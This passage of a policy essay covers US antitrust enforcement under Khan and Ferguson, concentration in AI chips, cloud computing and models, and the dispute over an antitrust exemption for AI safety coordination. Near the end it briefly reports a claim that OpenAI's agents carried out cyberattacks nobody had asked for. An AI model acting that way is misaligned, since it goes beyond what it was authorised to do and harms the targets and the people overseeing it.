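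The advertising case concerned the software that websites use to sell ad space. Google owned the leading exchange, where advertisers bid for that space, and made publishers use its management software to get full access to the exchange. Judge Leonie Brinkema called this coercive, but in September 2026 she refused to make Google sell the exchange. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quoted her as calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed." Google must instead change how its tools work with rivals' tools. According to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), Google had warned the court that the exchange handles 55 million requests a second and could not safely stop working.

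Mihir Kshirsagar, a former state enforcer now at Princeton, told Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup*, that government lawyers had not found enough engineers to rebut such warnings. Google was advertising how well its AI could rewrite code, which made it hard to see why separating two pieces of software would take so long. Barry Lynn agreed, and thought Kanter's team would have argued the point better than its successors did. He may be right, but in the search case Trump's DOJ lost even though it asked for the same sale of Chrome that Kanter's team had proposed.

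Lynn also told Hendrix that the lawsuits had restrained Google from disruptive takeovers. That is hard to reconcile with Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz, its largest acquisition ever. The DOJ cleared the deal after both verdicts against Google.

The Meta case was the closest to what Chris Hughes had asked for in 2019. The FTC wanted Meta, formerly Facebook, to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Just after Khan took office, a judge dismissed the first complaint because it offered too little evidence of monopoly power. Her staff wrote a more detailed one, which the court allowed to proceed. Both complaints defined the market as services for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube.

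Judge James Boasberg rejected that definition in November 2025. The FTC had to show that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial, and by then people were using Facebook and Instagram mainly to watch videos from strangers. Meta told the appeals court that posts from friends make up less than 15% of what users see on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). These figures could mean that TikTok forced Meta to change, or that Meta could neglect friends' posts because users had nowhere better to see them. Either way, the market changed during the nearly five years between the lawsuit and the verdict.

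Khan's lawsuit against Amazon makes a more conventional argument than her article, which was about prices that were too low. The FTC and 17 states allege that Amazon keeps prices too high by pressing merchants to buy its delivery services and punishing those who charge less on other websites. Eleanor Fox, an antitrust scholar at New York University, told Covert that the theory was "more traditional than radical" and should succeed under existing law if the FTC proves its facts. Khan replied to critics of the change that companies behave differently once they have won a market, and that as chair she could subpoena documents that a student could not see. Her answer is fair, but a victory over Amazon would not show whether courts accept her theory of predatory pricing.

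### Critics and defenders

Business groups and many Republicans accused Khan of exceeding the FTC's powers. Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner, resigned in protest in 2023. Covert reported that The Wall Street Journal published 76 critical editorials, columns and letters in Khan's first two years. Khan said she was only using powers that Congress had given the agency in 1914 and that her predecessors had neglected. A court agreed with the critics on noncompetes. The FTC later dropped its appeal, so no higher court has decided the question.

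Others pointed to her losses. Federal agencies have so far failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. That is a poor measure of Khan, since two of the cases were against Google and the third began before her term and went to trial after it. She did lose the Microsoft case and an earlier attempt to stop Meta from buying a maker of virtual-reality fitness apps. Khan said in 2022 that she did not judge success by a perfect record in court. An agency that brings only cases it is sure to win will leave unclear parts of the law unsettled, though each loss also gives the next defendant a precedent to cite.

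The charge that Khan deterred useful mergers is harder to assess, because deterrence was part of the aim. Companies notified the government of 3,520 deals in fiscal 2021 and 1,805 in fiscal 2023, but interest rates rose steeply in between, so the FTC was not solely responsible for the drop. Critics often cite Amazon's attempt to buy iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners. Amazon abandoned the deal in January 2024 after European regulators and the FTC opposed it. Less than two years later, iRobot went bankrupt and its Chinese manufacturer took it over. The company had already been losing sales to Chinese rivals. Still, the outcome did nothing for competition, and Khan's defenders should count it against her.

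### What changed after January 2025

In January 2025 Trump made Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who had voted against the noncompete ban, chair of the FTC. Ferguson kept the 2023 merger guidelines, arguing that businesses and courts need stability. The administration also continued all four cases against Google, Meta and Amazon. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a separate suit from Khan's time that accused it of tricking people into Prime subscriptions. A year later the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again, alleging that it had overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, Law360 reported in *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

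Other parts of the program ended quickly. The FTC dropped the Microsoft case in May 2025 and stopped defending the noncompete ban that September, saying it would pursue abusive clauses one company at a time. On August 13, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's competition order, ending the White House plan that directed agencies from agriculture to transportation to consider competition. The revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. For example, Americans can still buy hearing aids without a prescription, a change that Congress authorized in 2017 and the order sped up.

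Companies also found it easier to merge. The DOJ introduced a faster form of merger review. Lawyers at Paul Weiss called it commercially friendly and a departure from Biden's policy, according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*. Both agencies also resumed settling cases that Khan and Kanter would probably have taken to court.

One settlement, which let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy its rival Juniper Networks in 2025, led to a dispute inside the DOJ over the influence of lobbyists close to Trump. The department fired two senior antitrust officials, one of whom then publicly accused its leaders of favoring well-connected companies. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, has defended the role of political appointees in antitrust, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials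 (Law360, *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*).

State attorneys general have opposed some of the mergers that the federal agencies did not stop. In the first half of 2026, they acted on their own against the broadcaster Nexstar's purchase of Tegna and Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*.

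## Applying the agenda to cloud computing, chips and AI models

Khan criticized Amazon for running a marketplace while competing with the merchants who sold there. The largest cloud companies now have a similar relationship with AI developers. They rent out the computing power that developers need, own shares in some of them, and sell their own AI models.

### Where the market is concentrated

Writers on AI policy often divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Nvidia designs most of the chips for training and running models. Industry estimates of its 2025 share are around 80% or more, depending on the treatment of chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia has no factories and relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips. TSMC took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, according to the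 research firm TrendForce.

In cloud computing, Amazon had 29% of worldwide revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group. A newcomer would need to spend enormous sums to catch up. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. The four expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. That total is rough, since *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University, gives the same figure for five companies, including Oracle.

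AI models are harder to judge. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88% of business spending on language models in 2025, a higher combined share than the top three cloud companies have in their market. But OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27% in two years, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%. Amazon, by contrast, has led cloud computing since the industry began.

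### How an investment returns as cloud spending

In November 2025, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power, running on Nvidia's chips, from Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

Suppose Microsoft pays Anthropic one dollar for shares. Anthropic spends the dollar on Azure, and Microsoft records it as revenue. Microsoft has its dollar back, less the cost of running the data center, and still owns the shares. When Microsoft buys more chips, some of the dollar goes to Nvidia.

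In effect, Microsoft has paid for its shares in Anthropic with computing time. This is much like a landlord accepting a stake in a start-up instead of rent, which is not usually called a monopoly. Microsoft's investment could cover at most a sixth of the Azure commitment, so Anthropic has to find the rest from customers or other investors. The worry is that rival cloud companies can't compete for money Anthropic has already promised to Azure, and that investors may mistake the spending for independent demand.

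Critics worry more about a company that is supplier, shareholder and competitor at once. As a supplier, it can charge a developer more or make the developer wait for new chips. As a shareholder, it may learn the developer's plans. Because it also has its own competing models, it has a reason to use both advantages. Microsoft has all three roles with OpenAI. It held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. But in the same deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

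### What the federal agencies did

Khan's FTC took its first big step in this area in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released, when it sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British company that licenses chip designs to much of the industry. The deal was first valued at $40 billion. The FTC argued that Nvidia could withhold Arm's designs from rivals and see the confidential plans they shared with Arm. All four commissioners supported the suit. The companies gave up in February 2022, by which time British and European regulators were also investigating. Arm stayed independent, but Nvidia still came to dominate AI chips with products it had developed itself, and merger law doesn't apply to dominance gained that way.

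In March 2023, the FTC asked the public about competition in cloud computing. Commenters complained about fees for moving data out of a cloud, discounts tied to minimum spending, and software licenses that cost more when the software runs on a competitor's cloud.

In January 2024, the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to supply information about their AI partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The staff published a report on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic.

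The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity and rights to some of the developers' revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted, to control some decisions, or to be an exclusive supplier. The contracts required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. The partners also shared sensitive technical and business information. According to the staff, such terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing and engineers, raise the cost of switching clouds, and give the cloud companies information that competitors lacked. The staff did not find that anyone had broken the law.

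The commissioners agreed unanimously to let the staff publish its report. But Andrew Ferguson, joined by fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the section on possible harms, which he considered too speculative. The objection is reasonable, because a contract can show that Anthropic must buy from Amazon, but not that another developer went without chips as a result. The staff would have needed evidence from developers outside the partnerships to show that, and the FTC had sent orders only to the five companies inside them.

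As FTC chair, Ferguson has continued a broad investigation of Microsoft that the agency opened in late 2024. The agency is examining, among other issues, whether Microsoft makes it harder to use Windows and Office on rival clouds. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency was questioning Microsoft's competitors about cloud computing and AI. The investigation was still open in April, according to Chao (2026) in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*.

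The DOJ took the lead on Nvidia after it and the FTC divided up oversight of the AI industry in June 2024. According to press reports that year, it was investigating whether Nvidia penalized customers who also bought rivals' chips. It had not brought a case by the time Biden left office. The department often closes investigations without announcing it, so the status of this one is unclear.

### ESP's own work on AI

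In October 2023 ESP held a public conversation between Chris Hughes and Ganesh Sitaraman, who directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Ken Buck, a Republican congressman, attended. According to ESP's *Antimonopoly in the Age of AI* (2023), the speakers recommended structural separation at every layer from chips to apps, nondiscrimination rules, and a public option for scientific research. Sitaraman also credited Hughes and ESP with helping to create a group of people who understood anti-monopoly policy. He isn't an independent judge of ESP's work, because he was its guest and Vanderbilt later received the largest grant on ESP's 2024 tax return.

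The following April, ESP brought together 35 experts for a workshop, including technologists, scholars, advocates, union representatives and funders. Sitaraman and Omidyar Network, one of the Anti-Monopoly Fund's original donors, helped plan it. Chao (2024) sorted the resulting ideas under three verbs in *Building a New Political Economy for AI*. "Regulate" covered new laws, including structural separation, interoperability and perhaps a dedicated AI regulator. "Enforce" meant using existing antitrust, consumer, labor and civil rights law. "Build" meant public computing, more expertise in government, and public contracts that encourage competition.

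The list does not rank its 18 items, and some of them conflict. Stronger copyright, for example, would protect writers and artists whose work goes into training data, but it would make that data more expensive, which Google can afford more easily than a start-up can. Chao acknowledged that the group had no conclusive answers.

The April 2026 brief is more cautious about market structure. It recommends nondiscrimination rules, interoperability and public computing but leaves out structural separation, the first remedy ESP listed in 2023. Much of it is about jobs and household costs. It suggests restricting pricing algorithms, citing landlords who used RealPage's software and charged renters about $70 a month more. It also returns to ESP's original cause by proposing an income floor for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

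Several groups that received money from the Anti-Monopoly Fund now work on AI. The brief cites two of them, the Open Markets Institute and Demand Progress. ESP's known grants to them were for earlier campaigns and research, so those grants alone don't justify crediting ESP with their AI work.

### Four remedies for one start-up

The brief bases its nondiscrimination and interoperability proposals on *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article by Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley. Sitaraman and Narechania borrow from the laws that govern railroads, utilities and telephone networks, and want rules in place before a company abuses its position.

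Imagine a start-up that sells a customer-service chatbot. It rents chips for $3 an hour from a cloud company that sells a competing chatbot.

Under a nondiscrimination rule, the cloud company would have to give the start-up the same price and the same place in the queue for new chips as its own chatbot team. The queue requirement could help a lot. The price requirement is easy to get around, because the company can also charge its own team $3 an hour and the money stays within the company. If an hour costs $1 to provide, the company can still price its chatbot as though computing cost $1. A regulator would have to cap the price or check that the company's chatbot could make a profit while paying $3.

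Structural separation would remove the motive by making the cloud company sell its chatbot business and, under a strict rule, its stakes in other AI developers. Regulators would no longer need to audit its internal prices. But Google designs its chips and models together, and it would lose whatever it gains from doing so. A breakup would also cut off one of the strongest competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic from its main source of money and computing power.

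Interoperability would let a start-up leave its cloud provider. The government could ban exit fees and require standard data formats, but it would have more trouble making software written for Nvidia's chips run well on Google's, since engineers often have to rework the code. The right to leave would also help little when no other cloud provider has spare chips.

Public computing would give the start-up another source of computing power. The federal government has a small program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, that gives computing power to researchers and educators whose applications succeed. California has planned a more ambitious program, CalCompute, under SB 53, an AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. ESP's California affiliate was one of the bill's official sponsors, a much more direct role than ESP has had through most of its grants.

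Chao overstates CalCompute's status by describing it as a public option that SB 53 "established." The law provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. It did not require anyone to build the cluster. It also included no funding, and even the planning depended on a later appropriation. The imaginary start-up therefore could not have rented anything from CalCompute in 2026.

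Even if it were funded, a $1 billion cluster would be too small to do much to hold down prices across the market. It would cost less than 1% of what the four big technology companies spent on data centers in the first quarter of 2026. It could still support university research and some young companies.

### Is AI already competitive enough?

Jason Furman's criticism is hard for the anti-monopoly movement to dismiss, because he chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and in 2019 led a British review that called for tougher rules on digital platforms. In February 2026 he wrote in The New York Times that he had been wrong about AI companies. He argued that users can switch easily, so companies have to pass on the benefits of innovation. The standard subscription has stayed at $20 a month for three years while the products have improved greatly. For developers, performance that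 cost $20 per million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) in late 2022 now costs 40 cents, according to Furman's figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026). Furman still thinks that AI may need regulation to manage its risks, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong*.

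Khan's argument about Amazon's patient investors and below-cost prices is one possible answer, but it fits AI less well because several rich companies have been subsidizing AI at the same time, and none has driven out the others. The advantage from data may also be smaller. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in a Minnesota Law Review publication that AI companies now compete less to collect the most data and more to build better virtual environments in which models learn by doing. They also think that a little market power might be good for such an innovative industry.

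The partnerships also help developers, who need billions of dollars long before their products earn that much. Cloud companies can supply both the money and the computers. Without Amazon and Google, Anthropic might never have become a serious competitor to OpenAI. The DOJ had to consider this benefit in the Google search case. In November 2024, it asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected, and the DOJ dropped the request four months later.

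Chao cites Furman's essay and accepts that consumers can choose from plenty of affordable AI products. But she argues that this competition is fragile, because every developer depends on a few suppliers of chips and computing, some of which are also its competitors. Both can be right, since Furman mainly describes models and Chao describes infrastructure. The important question is whether the suppliers have taken advantage of their position.

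There is little evidence that they have done so against the largest developers. OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, and it also buys from Oracle and Google. Anthropic sells its models through all three of the biggest clouds. Small developers have less leverage, and their difficulties are less likely to be reported.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding tool, had to its Claude models, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. This was one of the clearest refusals to supply a rival. ESP's proposed nondiscrimination rule would apply to infrastructure providers, so it would not have covered this case unless it also applied to models.

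### The dispute over slowing down together

Anti-monopoly policy generally assumes that more competition is better, but in September 2026 the head of Anthropic warned that a commercial race could worsen the risks of AI, which he said had begun to speed up its own development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.

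Rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly appear to be agreeing to restrict output, and courts are hostile to that whatever the motive. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support and asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but said the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. The idea already had some support in Congress, where senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

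Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. Stan (2026) noted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. This may be the complaint's weakness, because executives who publicly approve of the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

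The Trump administration was hostile to an exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations, which he thought would together protect them from new competitors. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reflects the same objection. Its summary describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

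Anti-monopoly advocates reached the same conclusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse." Khan criticized a voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in late September, calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). She was also skeptical of a new FTC investigation into whether AI companies had deceived or harmed consumers, because Ferguson had said that Trump decides what the agency does.

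In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), almost none of the antitrust experts on a panel wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. A company can already describe a plan to the DOJ or the FTC and ask whether the agency would object. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies' request implies.

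How much room antitrust law leaves for cooperation depends on what the companies want to do. Sharing information about a new kind of cyberattack does not restrict output, and guidance could probably cover it. An agreement to delay better models is much harder to defend. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and said such arguments belonged in Congress.

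Khan also wants Congress to act, and compares AI with railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. A law that slowed every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because competitors may lobby together for legislation. Such a law would not satisfy Ferguson, who worries that regulation keeps newcomers out. Without one, a company that thinks AI is moving too fast can slow down without antitrust risk only if it acts alone. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down.
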